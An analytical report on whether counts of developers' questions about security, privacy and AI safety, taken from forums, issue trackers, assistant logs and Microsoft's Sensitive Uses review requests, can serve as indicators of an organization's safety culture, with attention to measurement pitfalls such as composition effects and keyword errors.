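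Yardim and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with 80 freelancers, whom they randomly assigned to four groups of 20. They scored the code from 0 to 7 for standard precautions such as hashing (scrambling a password irreversibly) and salting (adding random data first, so that identical passwords don't look identical). Developers who handed in plain-text storage then received a security instruction and a chance to revise their work. The average scores were:

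| Instruction at the start | First submission | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Use an AI tool | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Store the password securely | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Both | 3.3 | 3.9 |

One sentence about security roughly tripled the average score of the first submissions. The group that started with no instruction ended with the highest average, so most of its members could evidently do the work, or find out how, once somebody asked them to.

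Of the 40 developers who received the security instruction at the start, 31 said they would have stored the password securely without it. Of the 40 who didn't receive it, only 6 used any hashing in their first submission. Developers were assigned at random, so the two groups should have been similar, and most of the 31 were probably wrong about what they would have done.

The researchers also ran a smaller version with 21 students, whose screens they recorded. Two students who had trouble with add-on libraries asked ChatGPT how to hash a password without them. The one who specified a random salt got code that included one and scored 5, while the other got code with no salt and scored 2. Someone counting security questions in a log would count both students as asking about security. A third student received an answer that recommended a strong hashing method partway through, and copied everything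 except that recommendation.

These experiments show that prompting people to think about security changes their work, but they don't isolate the effect of asking, because the instruction changed the developers' goals as well as what they typed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues came closer to testing wording alone by sending 1,126 real coding requests to five newer models with different introductions. Telling a model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably reduce the average severity of the flaws in its code, but listing the specific flaws a scanner had found usually did. However, average severity doesn't show whether a wording reduced the number of flaws.

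A prompt to think about security can also fail when the person trusts a bad answer. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave some of their 76 freelancers a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to recommend MD5, an outdated hashing method. Security prompts, warnings and written guidelines made the developers more aware of security, but 32% of those who learned that the recommendation was insecure still accepted weak code, thinking it was secure.

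### From a developer's questions to a company's

*Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (Ferrari, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether students who ask more about security do better on a security assignment. The researchers studied 26 cybersecurity master's students who used ChatGPT to repair a vulnerable web application, and sorted their chats into 14 kinds of use. Students who asked for an explanation of a security measure scored half a point lower out of 100 than those who didn't, a negligible difference. No single kind of use predicted marks after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

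Students' marks were about three points higher for each additional way they used ChatGPT, but the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6 points). The pattern may also arise simply because students who worked harder tried more things.

A question therefore seems to help an individual when it names a specific danger and the person understands the answer well enough to use it. Experience matters too. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to pay attention to security. They found that developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code, while access to Gemini made no significant difference. Experienced developers might ask better questions, or they might write secure code without asking any.

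Even if individuals who ask about safety reliably work more safely, the same may not be true of whole organizations, because a company can make work safer in ways that remove the need to ask. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, 41 of the 44 developers wrote connection code that properly checked that the server's certificate was genuine, mostly because Java does this by default. None of them checked the server's name, a step they had to program themselves. A company that built the name check into its tools would get safer code and perhaps fewer questions.

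A company-wide total can also hide a team that never asks about security. If nine teams double their security questions and the tenth asks none, the total rises, but an attacker can still get in through the tenth team's code.

The password experiments fit the idea that questions follow what managers pay attention to, because one sentence in the task changed how developers worked. But if a manager added a line about security to every task template, developers who pasted the template into their prompts would produce many security questions without thinking about security.

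## What sets off safety-related questions on public forums

Managers can prompt engineers to ask about safety, and so can a new law or a change in an app store's rules, which can affect thousands of companies at once. Public forums are a good place to look for this effect because posts are dated and anyone can read them. The richest evidence concerns privacy, which, like AI safety, often means extra work for developers while mostly benefiting other people.

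### Privacy on an Android forum

Li, Louie and colleagues (2020), in *How Developers Talk About Personal Data*, analyzed r/androiddev, a Reddit forum for Android app developers. They searched for 44 personal data terms, such as "phone number" and "location", rather than the word "privacy", because they wanted to include developers who handled personal data without mentioning privacy. Most of the terms came from four privacy laws. After the researchers removed false matches by hand, such as "job location", 207 threads containing 4,772 posts remained. Two of the researchers read every post and marked the threads in which developers discussed privacy in some depth, for instance by asking whether an app needed the data or whether its users had consented.

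Only 43 of the threads, or 21%, did so, and the share depended heavily on what had started the thread:

| What the thread was for | Discussed privacy in depth | Mentioned a risky data practice |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an app or feature | 13% | 67% |
| Solving a technical problem | about 10% | 47% |
| Getting feedback on a finished app | about 10% | 53% |
| Reacting to an outside event | 81% | 26% |
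| Sharing knowledge or opinions | about 10% | 13% |

Outside events prompted 28 threads. Half of these were about new versions of Android, and the rest were about Google's app store policies, users' reviews or new privacy laws. The 28 threads made up less than a seventh of the sample but accounted for about 23 of the 43 privacy discussions. They were also long, averaging 46 posts each, compared with about 6 for technical problems. Counting posts instead of threads would give outside events roughly twice as much weight.

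In these threads, developers asked what they had to change after Google restricted what apps could do or a legislature passed a law. A rise in such questions is therefore a lagging indicator of outside pressure. It is also weak evidence about any one company's culture, because both careful and careless developers need their apps to work on the next version of Android.

Some of the questions didn't ask for help protecting users. When Android 10 stopped ordinary apps from reading a phone's permanent identification number, one developer asked for a substitute that would identify the device for its whole lifetime. In a similar case, another forum member asked in reply whether the app really needed a permanent identifier. Li and colleagues counted a thread if any post in it discussed privacy, so the concern about privacy could come entirely from the replies.

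The planning threads are more worrying. Two thirds of them mentioned a risky practice, such as sending personal data off the phone or sharing it with another company, usually for a legitimate reason. Across planning, technical problems and feedback, 97 threads mentioned a risky practice, and only 12 of those discussed privacy. Eleven of the 12 discussed it in terms of security, such as how to store passwords. Developers rarely asked about collecting less data, or telling users what an app collects, during planning, when they could most easily have acted on the answers.

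Li and colleagues suggest that many developers know too little about what could go wrong to ask the right questions, which fits Miyake and Norman's theory. But they couldn't compare what developers said with what developers did. The forum's guidance may also partly explain the lack of questions, since it told people to work out where their data would be stored and whether they had a proper privacy policy before posting an app idea.

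### Clients, companies and platforms

In *Understanding Privacy-Related Questions on Stack Overflow*, Tahaei, Vaniea and Saphra (2020) studied a question-and-answer site for programmers. They found 1,733 questions with "privacy" in the title or tags, about one in every 10,000 on the site. They read a random sample of 315, set aside 21 that were unclear or about something else, and looked for what had led each person to ask. Personal concerns and the requirements of clients or companies accounted for 49%, messages and rules from platforms such as Google, Apple and Facebook for 46%, and laws for only 2%.

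The 49% is hard to interpret because it includes every question that gave no reason. Some of the people asking may have been worried about their users, while others may have been responding to a rule they didn't mention. Platforms are therefore the largest driver that anyone can identify with confidence. In a typical case, a developer adds an advertising library that uses a sensitive permission. Google then demands a privacy policy, and the developer, who believes the app collects nothing sensitive, asks why on Stack Overflow.

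Laws probably matter more than the 2% figure suggests, since platforms turn legal requirements into their own rules. *Understanding Privacy-Related Advice on Stack Overflow* (Tahaei, Li and Vaniea, 2022) examined 119 accepted answers about protecting users' privacy. Much of the advice was about complying with regulations, though askers had seldom named a law as their reason for asking.

Some questions also suggested concern for users. In 24% of the sampled questions, Tahaei and colleagues found developers trying to do things like collect less data or mask personal details, on their own initiative or because a client wanted it. In another 6%, developers were looking for ways around privacy protections or asking why they needed them. One wanted to read the make, model and serial number of a visitor's computer from inside a web browser.

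The two studies also differ in what they could detect. A search for "privacy" finds people who already think they have a privacy problem, so it can show what drives them to ask but not how many others should have asked. Li and colleagues could estimate that number because they started from situations that involved personal data. An AI company that wanted to know whether its engineers were overlooking risks would need a similar starting point, such as a list of every project that used customer data, to compare with its question log.

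Platforms can also influence what developers mean by privacy. Tahaei and colleagues cite Greene and Shilton's comparison of an iOS developer forum with an Android one. The iOS developers were more concerned with notice and consent, which Apple promotes, while Android developers presented privacy as an extra feature that could make an app stand out. Two companies could ask different privacy questions because they build for different phones.

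### Before and after two privacy laws

If outside events set off questions, the topics on a forum should change when a major law arrives. Parsons, Schrider and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Developers Privacy Concerns Through Reddit Thread Analysis*, looked for such a change in 437,317 threads from 2014 to 2022 on three developer forums. They picked out posts with privacy-related keywords, used a classifier to find the questions, and grouped words that tended to occur together into topics. They compared the topics before and after the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA).

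Topics containing words such as "policy", "consent" and "cookie" became more common after the laws, but the emotional tone of the posts showed no clear change. We would expect this if developers were asking about new obligations without caring more about privacy. But it is weak evidence that their attitudes stayed the same, because the researchers measured tone with a general tool for social media posts.

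The effects of the GDPR and the CCPA are hard to separate. Parsons and colleagues divided the threads at April 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR, and at June 2018, when California passed the CCPA. But the GDPR took effect in late May 2018, so much of the change they found after the CCPA could be a response to the GDPR. They acknowledge that the periods overlap. Their question classifier was also only 71% accurate on a test set where labeling everything a statement would have been 54% accurate.

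The law may have had only a modest effect on the number of questions. Tahaei and colleagues counted 204 Stack Overflow questions mentioning privacy in 2017 and 234 in 2018, an increase of 15%. Such questions continued at about the same rate in the first seven and a half months of 2019. A law can apparently change the content of developers' questions much more than their number.

Haghighi, LaChance and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Online Forums in Developer Understanding of Privacy Law*, studied who takes part in such discussions and why. They surveyed members of Reddit forums about European privacy law and analyzed 2,248 posts from two of them. They received 522 survey responses and discarded more than half as careless, incomplete or probably automated. Of the remaining 223 people, 48% had technical jobs, only about 20% worked in software development, half were in North America, and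 80% dealt with the GDPR at work.

Among 78 people who explained in their own words why they started threads, 47% wanted to share knowledge or experience and only 13% wanted advice or feedback. When the survey instead listed "seeking advice or feedback" as a possible motive, 86% of those who started threads agreed it applied to them. The true importance of advice-seeking presumably lies between these figures. People with privacy certifications were more strongly motivated to share what they knew, so a growing number of posts could mean more experts had joined.

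The survey and the posts also differed on what people found difficult. Survey respondents most often chose data protection impact assessments (formal reviews of the risks to people's data), while the posts were most often about consent. An organization that relied on only one of them could easily focus its training on the wrong topic.

### What developers ask about AI

Developers' discussions of AI are also mostly about whatever is stopping them from working. Rumriankit, Monden and colleagues (2026), in *How Developers Discuss Generative AI*, studied the public issue tracker of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, where anyone can report a bug or request a feature. They searched for terms such as "Copilot", "Claude" and "LLM" and found 43,806 issues from January 2021 to early June 2026. Many mentioned AI only in passing, so they trained a classifier to remove these, which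 left 25,227.

They estimated the themes from a hand-labelled sample, of which 169 issues passed the filter:

| Theme | Share | Approximate number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | 49.1% | 83 |
| Productivity and workflow | 20.7% | 35 |
| Security | 8.9% | 15 |
| Testing | 3.0% | 5 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the AI) | 2.4% | 4 |
| Code generation | 1.2% | 2 |
| Documentation | 1.2% | 2 |
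| Licensing | 0.6% | 1 |
| Unrelated to AI | 13.0% | 22 |

The sample had only 15 security issues, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 14%. That range probably overstates developers' interest in security. Of the 25 largest topics that a computer model found in the full set, the researchers classed only one as security, and it was about trouble signing in.

Hallucination and licensing are major topics in research on the risks of AI coding tools, but they seldom appear in these issues. Developers may care about them but not report them, because people file an issue when they want the VS Code team to fix something, and the team can't do much about the copyright status of a model's training data. Rumriankit and colleagues think surveys and issue trackers capture different parts of developers' experience and shouldn't replace one another.

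The number of issues matching the search terms rose from 3,168 in 2024 to 20,278 in 2025, as Microsoft built chat and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) into the editor. Subjects such as notebooks and keyboard shortcuts made up a smaller share of the issues over time. The researchers attribute this decline in share to the increase in AI issues rather than to a loss of interest in the older subjects, which makes it an example of a composition effect.

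Most people who file VS Code issues are using AI tools to write other software. *What Challenges Do Developers Face in AI Agent Systems?* (Asgari, Panichella and colleagues, 2025) instead covers people who build AI agents. It sorts 3,191 Stack Overflow questions into seven topics and 64,098 issues from 18 GitHub projects into thirteen. None of the twenty topics is called safety or security.

On Stack Overflow, the topic closest to safety was "robustness, reliability and evaluation", the smallest of the seven, with just under 10% of questions. The largest, with about 22%, was trouble installing software. But safety-related questions can also appear under engineering labels. Nearly a third of the sampled questions about orchestration (how an agent's steps fit together) concerned execution policies and human control, or roughly 4% of all the questions.

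The GitHub topic closest to safety was "policy and template enforcement friction", which accounted for 8.9% of issues. It covers guardrails and compliance, but also routine matters such as a model's required output format. The topic grew steadily from mid-2024, and 45% of its issues were still open, the highest proportion of any topic. The word "friction" suggests that some of these developers may have wanted fewer guardrails.

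People may have asked about safety even though none of the seven topics was about it. A topic model with so few topics has to merge small subjects into larger ones, so a subject that accounted for 2% of questions would probably disappear even if its share later doubled. Defining safety questions beforehand and searching for them directly would be better for early warning.

### Why keywords mislead

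Keywords are the obvious way to search directly for safety questions. Rumriankit and colleagues found low agreement between the themes that keywords suggested and the themes they assigned after reading the issues. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.28 for whole topics and only 0.18 for individual issues. If chance alone would produce 30% agreement, a kappa of 0.18 means that the two methods agree about 43% of the time.

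In one case, a topic's keywords suggested screen recording, but its issues were general complaints that Copilot had failed. Nearly 45% of the issues in the unfiltered sample contained a search term but had nothing to do with AI. "Cursor", for example, is both an AI code editor and the pointer on a screen. Stack Overflow has the same problem with "privacy", which some programmers type when they mean "private", a technical label for parts of a program.

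Only one person labelled the VS Code issues, with help from an AI model. When that person relabelled 300 of them without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets agreed with a kappa of 0.73, so inconsistent labelling explains only part of the mismatch between the labels and the keywords.

Careful readers also disagree about which questions concern privacy. For *Evaluating Privacy Questions From Stack Overflow* (2023), pairs of annotators read 270 questions. At least one annotator marked 95 of them as concerning privacy, but both marked only 54. A company would therefore put the privacy share at 35% if it counted questions marked by either annotator, or 20% if it required both.

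Classification errors can also hide a real change. Suppose a log contains 1,000 questions a quarter, 20 of them about safety, and a keyword filter catches 80% of the safety questions but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The filter flags 65 questions, of which 49 are false alarms. If the number of real safety questions doubles to 40, the filter flags 80, an increase of only 23%.

The phrase "AI safety" is also a problem because people use it to mean different things. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who build products on existing AI models and analyzed 16 of the interviews. When asked for their thoughts on AI safety, the developers talked about failures in their own systems, such as invented facts, leaks of private data and offensive answers. One also included the danger of pasting in AI-written code with a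 critical bug.

When developers brought up subjects such as superintelligence, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures, so the interviews can't show how much developers worry about larger risks. The developers' first answers are still informative because the opening question was broad. A filter built from AI safety researchers' terms, such as "misalignment" and "catastrophic", would miss most of what these developers meant by safety.

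### From a profession's forum to one company

Even if every question on a forum were classified correctly, the results would reveal little about the safety culture of a particular organization. The 1,733 privacy questions on Stack Overflow came from 1,684 people, so almost everybody asked only once. Nobody could use them to follow one engineer over time, let alone one employer. Engineers at AI companies may also be unable to describe an unreleased model in public, which would keep some of the most important questions off the forums.

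The companies that appear on public forums may not be typical. Santos, Haghighi and colleagues note in *Patterns of Inquiry in a Community Forum for Legal Compliance* that developers' access to legal advice depends on the size and maturity of their organization, and that some use Reddit to supplement it. A company that hired a good privacy lawyer might therefore stop appearing on the forum just as its culture improved. This effect has limits, since most of the people Haghighi and colleagues surveyed had lawyers at their company, and the majority still looked for outside advice at least occasionally.

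Forums may be more useful as a comparison for a company's internal log. If privacy questions rise by 60% in the same month both at a company and on the forums, the likely cause is a new law or platform rule. If they rise only at the company, the cause is probably internal. A rule change can also serve as a rough test, because it reaches every team at about the same time. If most teams ask about a new rule within a fortnight and one team doing similar work never does, somebody should find out whether that team has already dealt with the rule or hasn't noticed it. Comparisons with forums only work while developers keep using them, and Stack Overflow has received fewer questions as developers have turned to AI assistants.

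## How the move to AI assistants changed which questions are visible

Programmers posted 207,204 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014, more than in any other month. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, or 99.3% fewer. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported both figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying Stack Overflow's database.

At 1,442 questions a month, the forum is almost useless for tracking a rare subject. Tahaei and colleagues found 234 questions that mentioned privacy among the nearly 1.9 million asked in 2018. If the share stayed the same, the forum would receive about two privacy questions a year.

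AI assistants are not the only cause of the decline. Annual question totals stayed above two million from 2013 to 2017 but had fallen to 1.3 million by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's rules on AI content also affected the totals. But after 2022 the totals fell far faster, to 109,000 in 2025. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

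The best early estimate of ChatGPT's own effect comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT: its Russian-language version and a Chinese programming forum, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and two mathematics forums, since the free version was then poor at mathematics. Six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other sites. Some people on those sites were probably using ChatGPT too, so the true effect may have been larger.

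That figure covers answers as well as questions. For questions alone, the average drop over the six months was about 10%, and the evidence for it was weaker, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

### Why counts of the same month disagree

Journalists have published different counts of the questions asked on Stack Overflow in December 2025. Futurism's *Stack Underflow* gives 3,607, Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gives 3,862, and Oh's *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* gives 6,866. By August 2026, the Data Explorer showed only 3,314 for December 2025.

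The highest figure includes questions that were later deleted, according to the label on Oh's chart, as quoted in the blog post *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026). The Data Explorer's standard count excludes deleted questions, and the other two figures probably do too.

Counts that exclude deleted questions keep shrinking as more questions are deleted. According to the rules for automatic deletion on Meta Stack Exchange, the forum where users discuss how the network runs, software removes many closed questions after nine days, unanswered questions with negative scores after 30 days, and unanswered questions with few views after a year. The counts of 3,862, 3,607 and 3,314 differ as one would expect if people had counted the same month at successively later dates. The count for July 2026 has also fallen. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a blog post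 based on the site's official data service, gives 1,346.

The August figure of 3,314 is comparable with the 1,442 and 207,204 above, since all three leave out deleted questions. The 6,866 is a better measure of how often people asked, because it includes questions that software later removed. If both counts are correct, about half of December's questions had disappeared by August.

A company could make the same mistake with its own log. If its help desk deletes or merges unanswered tickets after a few months, the latest quarter will look busier than the same quarter a year earlier. The missing tickets will also tend to be the ones nobody dealt with, which matter a great deal in studying safety culture. Saving a copy of each month's questions at a fixed age, such as 30 days, would make the quarters comparable. Keeping the deleted tickets would do the same and also preserve the questions nobody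 dealt with.

### Which questions left

People stopped asking some kinds of questions on Stack Overflow faster than others. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the site from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They sampled 30 questions a day about the programming language Python, 54,600 in all, and used a language model to label each one as basic, intermediate or advanced. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% to 6.7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%.

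The labels are less certain than these figures suggest. Four human annotators read 324 questions and agreed on only 124, and Han and colleagues checked the model against those clearer cases. A second measure, the number of branches and loops in the code people posted, also rose, but by only about 5% relative to its earlier trend across 13 languages. The direction of the change seems reliable, but its size is uncertain.

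Topics that had been common before ChatGPT also lost share to rare ones, presumably because a model trained on thousands of questions about a topic can answer new ones. For example, questions tagged with OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% of Python questions to 0.150%. New AI safety topics could gain share in the same way, without anyone becoming more interested in them.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that ChatGPT was displacing more than beginners' posts. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by people with one to ten previous posts fell by about 22%, nearly the same as the fall for people with 11 to 100. This can fit with Han and colleagues' findings, which concern how hard the questions were rather than how much the people asking them had posted before. An experienced programmer who has forgotten how to sort a list also asks a basic question, and can now ask a chatbot.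 Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data also stop after six months, when the change Han and colleagues describe had barely begun.

### A safety share that rises by itself

Suppose someone had used these questions to track safety culture among programmers. Han and colleagues did not measure how many questions concerned safety, so this example uses invented rates of 1% for basic questions, 3% for intermediate ones and 8% for advanced ones. The rates stay constant because the example assumes that nobody's behaviour towards safety changes.

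The published shares of the three levels add up to 101.8% before the release and 95.6% after it, probably because some are averages over a period and others cover a single week. The table shows each set rescaled to total 100%.

| Level | Share before | Share after | Invented safety rate | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 32.9% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
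| Intermediate | 52.4% | 36.7% | 3% | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| Advanced | 14.7% | 56.3% | 8% | 1.18 | 4.50 |
| All questions | 100% | 100% | | **3.1%** | **5.7%** |

The share of forum questions that concern safety rises from about 3.1% to 5.7% entirely because the mix of questions has changed. People now take basic questions, which are seldom about safety, to chatbots, and most of the questions left on the forum are of a kind that is more often about safety.

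The number of safety questions would meanwhile have fallen. Han and colleagues estimate that three years after the release, the number of questions across 30 languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If 10,000 questions became 2,000, the number of safety questions would have fallen from 308 to about 113. A reader would be wrong to infer a growing concern for safety from the larger share, or a collapse in concern from the smaller count.

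The remedy is to hold the mix of questions fixed. Epidemiologists do this when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. For each level of difficulty, take the current safety rate, but weight it by that level's share in the starting period:

fixed-mix safety share = sum over levels of (starting share of level × current safety rate within level)

In this example, the fixed-mix share is 3.1% both before and after, so the apparent rise disappears. The method can also reveal a real change that the raw share does not show. If programmers had become less careful and the safety rate at every level had dropped by a quarter, the raw share would still have risen from 3.1% to 4.3%, but the fixed-mix share would have fallen to 2.3%.

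Even the direction of the effect depends on the invented rates. If 8% of basic questions and 1% of advanced ones concerned safety, the same shift would have halved the safety share. An organization has to measure these rates in its own log before it can know whether a change in the mix of questions will raise or lower the share.

Holding the mix fixed can make the result depend on a handful of questions. In the smaller log of 2,000 questions, only about 140 are basic, and one or two of those would concern safety. By chance, the number could easily be none or three. Because basic questions keep a third of the weight, that alone could put the fixed-mix share anywhere from 2.7% to 3.5%. The method also corrects only for labelled differences. If the advanced questions that still reach the forum are the ones chatbots failed to answer, they may differ from earlier advanced questions in ways the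 label "advanced" doesn't capture.

A company that gives its engineers an AI assistant should record the date, sort help-desk questions from before and after it by type, and distrust any trend that spans that date.

### The precedent of Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, is the best-known attempt to get early warning from what people ask. It used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. A good estimate would have been useful because the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took a week or two to arrive.

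Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues explained in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that Google's engineers had looked through 50 million search terms for those that best fitted 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by coincidence. Because flu happens in winter, searches for other winter events could also fit the data. The first version largely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began out of season. Google revised the model, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point in early 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

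Lazer and colleagues suggested two reasons for the later errors. Alarming news about flu may have led healthy people to search for it. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Google had not published the search terms it used, so outsiders couldn't confirm either explanation.

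Both problems apply to questions about AI safety, because an accident in the news or an update to an assistant can prompt questions at careful and careless companies alike. An update can also reduce questions if the assistant starts giving safety warnings that answer them in advance.

Lazer and colleagues also found that three-week-old CDC figures predicted the current level of flu better than Google's estimates did, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone. Searches were useful, but only as a supplement to a slower and more reliable measure. This comparison bears on whether a question log adds anything to what managers already know.

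An AI company would find it harder to spot errors in a safety indicator than Google did with its flu estimates. The CDC published new flu figures every week, so Google's errors eventually became obvious. An AI company has few serious failures to check its indicator against, so the indicator could grow less accurate for years before anybody noticed.

### Could assistant logs replace the forums?

Many of the missing questions still exist in the records of AI assistants. Stack Overflow's head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argued that predictions of the site's demise "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". The company has an interest in saying so, but the point holds for questions.

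Those records would be better evidence than a forum in some respects. They are much larger, they show when in a project somebody asked, and an employer can tell which team that person is on. People may also ask a chatbot things they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague.

That last advantage also makes questions to a chatbot weak evidence about psychological safety, because asking one involves little risk of looking foolish or annoying a manager. An engineer who asks an assistant whether a dataset is safe to use, and never raises it with the review team, may be saving everyone time or may be afraid of the review team. Somebody would need both the assistant's logs and the review team's to see that questions were moving from one to the other, and would still have to ask the engineer why.

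Access is the larger obstacle. WildChat, the public collection that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used, ends in May 2024 and doesn't record where its users work. Beyond that, outsiders have to rely on what suppliers choose to publish about their users as a whole.

The largest such study is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI. They had a language model classify about a million conversations so that no researcher had to read them. Messages about work fell from 47% of the total in June 2024 to 27% a year later, because personal use grew faster. This is another composition effect, since a subject that made up a constant share of work messages would have lost over 40% of its share of all messages. Only about 4% of messages were about computer programming.

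The study covered personal accounts and left out the plans that companies buy for their staff. An engineer at an AI company would normally use a company account for work, so the most relevant questions were missing.

The *Anthropic Economic Index*, a series of reports on the use of Anthropic's Claude models, has more about programming. The first report, from February 2025, matched millions of conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks and found that 37% involved computing and mathematical work. Later reports added use by businesses through Anthropic's programming interface, and one from January 2026 also separated work from study and personal use. The reports are useful for studying the economy, but a list of occupational tasks has no category for asking whether something is safe, so a question about leaking customer data would probably count as debugging or database work.

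A supplier could run a similar analysis for safety questions and even compare its customers. But that would mean using confidential conversations to measure the safety culture of other companies, including some of its competitors, and few customers would agree to it.

Employers have better access to their own staff's questions. In 2024, OpenAI introduced a tool that lets companies on its largest business plan export employees' conversations for compliance purposes. Other products have given managers only totals, such as how many people used a coding assistant and how many of its suggestions they accepted, without showing what people asked.

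Even with the full text, counting questions is becoming harder. PPC Land reports that about half of professional developers in a 2025 survey used AI agents or planned to. An engineer who hands a whole task to an agent may type one instruction where they once asked ten questions, and the agent may deal with a safety problem without mentioning it. Some of the text in the log will come from software, since agents can send prompts to each other and an assistant can draft a person's question.

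People may also change what they type once they know that their employer can read their prompts. In *Chilling Effects*, published in 2016, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views dropped after June 2013, when newspapers revealed how widely the US government was monitoring the internet, even though reading the articles was legal and most readers had nothing to hide. An engineer has less to fear from an employer than from an intelligence agency, but the employer is much more likely to recognize who asked "Did we break our own policy?"

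The engineer could ask the same question from a personal account at home. The company's log would then contain fewer safety questions, and confidential information might go to a supplier the company has no contract with.

Reporting only group totals would reduce the fear, especially if the company never published figures for small groups. But a minimum group size of 20, say, would hide any trouble in a team of eight. A company that analyzes prompts should at least compare safety questions with other questions in the weeks before and after it announces the analysis. If safety questions drop the week of the announcement while other questions hold steady, the announcement is the most likely cause.

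## Requests to review teams and help desks in AI development

When an engineer asks their company's review team a question, the record usually shows which team asked, which product the question was about, and what the reviewers replied. Companies seldom share these records with outsiders, but since 2024 Microsoft has published figures on requests to its Sensitive Uses program, which reviews the company's riskier uses of AI.

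### How a Sensitive Uses review works

Microsoft employees must report a project to the program if its foreseeable use or misuse meets any of three criteria. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gives an example of each:

- The system could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, like software that decides who gets healthcare first.
- It could cause significant physical or psychological injury, like a system that raises safety alerts at an industrial site.
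- It could restrict people's human rights, as cameras with image recognition in public places might restrict freedom of assembly.

*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a page on Microsoft's training site, follows a facial recognition case through Microsoft's review process. An employee submits the case through a central intake tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague with extra training and duties in this area, gathers the facts, assesses how the system could affect people, and checks whether reviewers have already given guidance on a similar case. If they haven't, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to a group of specialists.

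The central team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and cybersecurity experts. It can also call on a panel of colleagues who specialize in human rights, privacy and security. The product team gets back a list of requirements, which often go beyond the company's general rules. For example, reviewers of Smart Impression, a tool that drafts the summary of a radiologist's report, helped its developers identify the risk that a draft would mention something the radiologist hadn't found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the developers left the tool off by default and required a radiologist to approve every draft before it entered a patient's record.

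Reviewers can also refuse requests. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition in body-worn and dashboard cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. The company called that use "premature". Its accounts of the program don't include the number of requests refused.

### Building a series from three reports

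Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, published in May 2024, put the number of submissions since 2019 at over 900, including 300 in 2023. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) put the total at over 1,900, including more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. In its description of the program, the 2025 report said that 77% of the 2024 consultations concerned generative AI, but not how many consultations there were. Subtraction gives rough figures for the missing periods, if the first total runs to the end of 2023:

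| Period | Submissions | Per month | Topics reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | about 600 (inferred) | 13 | None |
| 2023 | 300 | 25 | Nearly 70% generative AI |
| January 2024–June 2025 | about 550 (inferred) | 31 | 77% generative AI (2024 only) |
| July 2025–June 2026 | over 450 | 38 | Over 30% agentic AI |

On these figures, the monthly rate rose by half between 2023 and 2025–26. But Microsoft doesn't say when the count of 900 ended. If it included cases up to April 2024, just before the report came out, the next 550 arrived in 14 months, or about 39 a month. In that case, monthly requests grew quickly until some point in 2024 and have been flat since. The totals are also rounded, and the company counted submissions "received" in its first report and "processed" in its latest, so a backlog could shift cases from one period to another.

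The topics are no easier to follow over time. Microsoft had previously given a share for generative AI, but in 2026 it gave one for agentic AI (systems built around AI agents) instead. The new figure is also uncertain, because Microsoft applies it to two different totals. In two passages, Microsoft says that over 30% of the Sensitive Uses cases involved agentic AI, which would be about 135 cases. In a summary elsewhere in the report, it applies 30% to the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features it reviewed before release, which would be about 750. Both statements could be true, but somebody may have attached the percentage to the wrong total.

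### What could have caused the growth

Changes in what Microsoft builds could explain most of the increase. Generative AI already made up nearly 70% of cases in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In 2024, Microsoft received more submissions about health and life sciences than about any other field, and these projects often meet two of the three criteria. A company that starts selling AI tools to hospitals will send more cases to its reviewers even if its engineers are no more careful than before.

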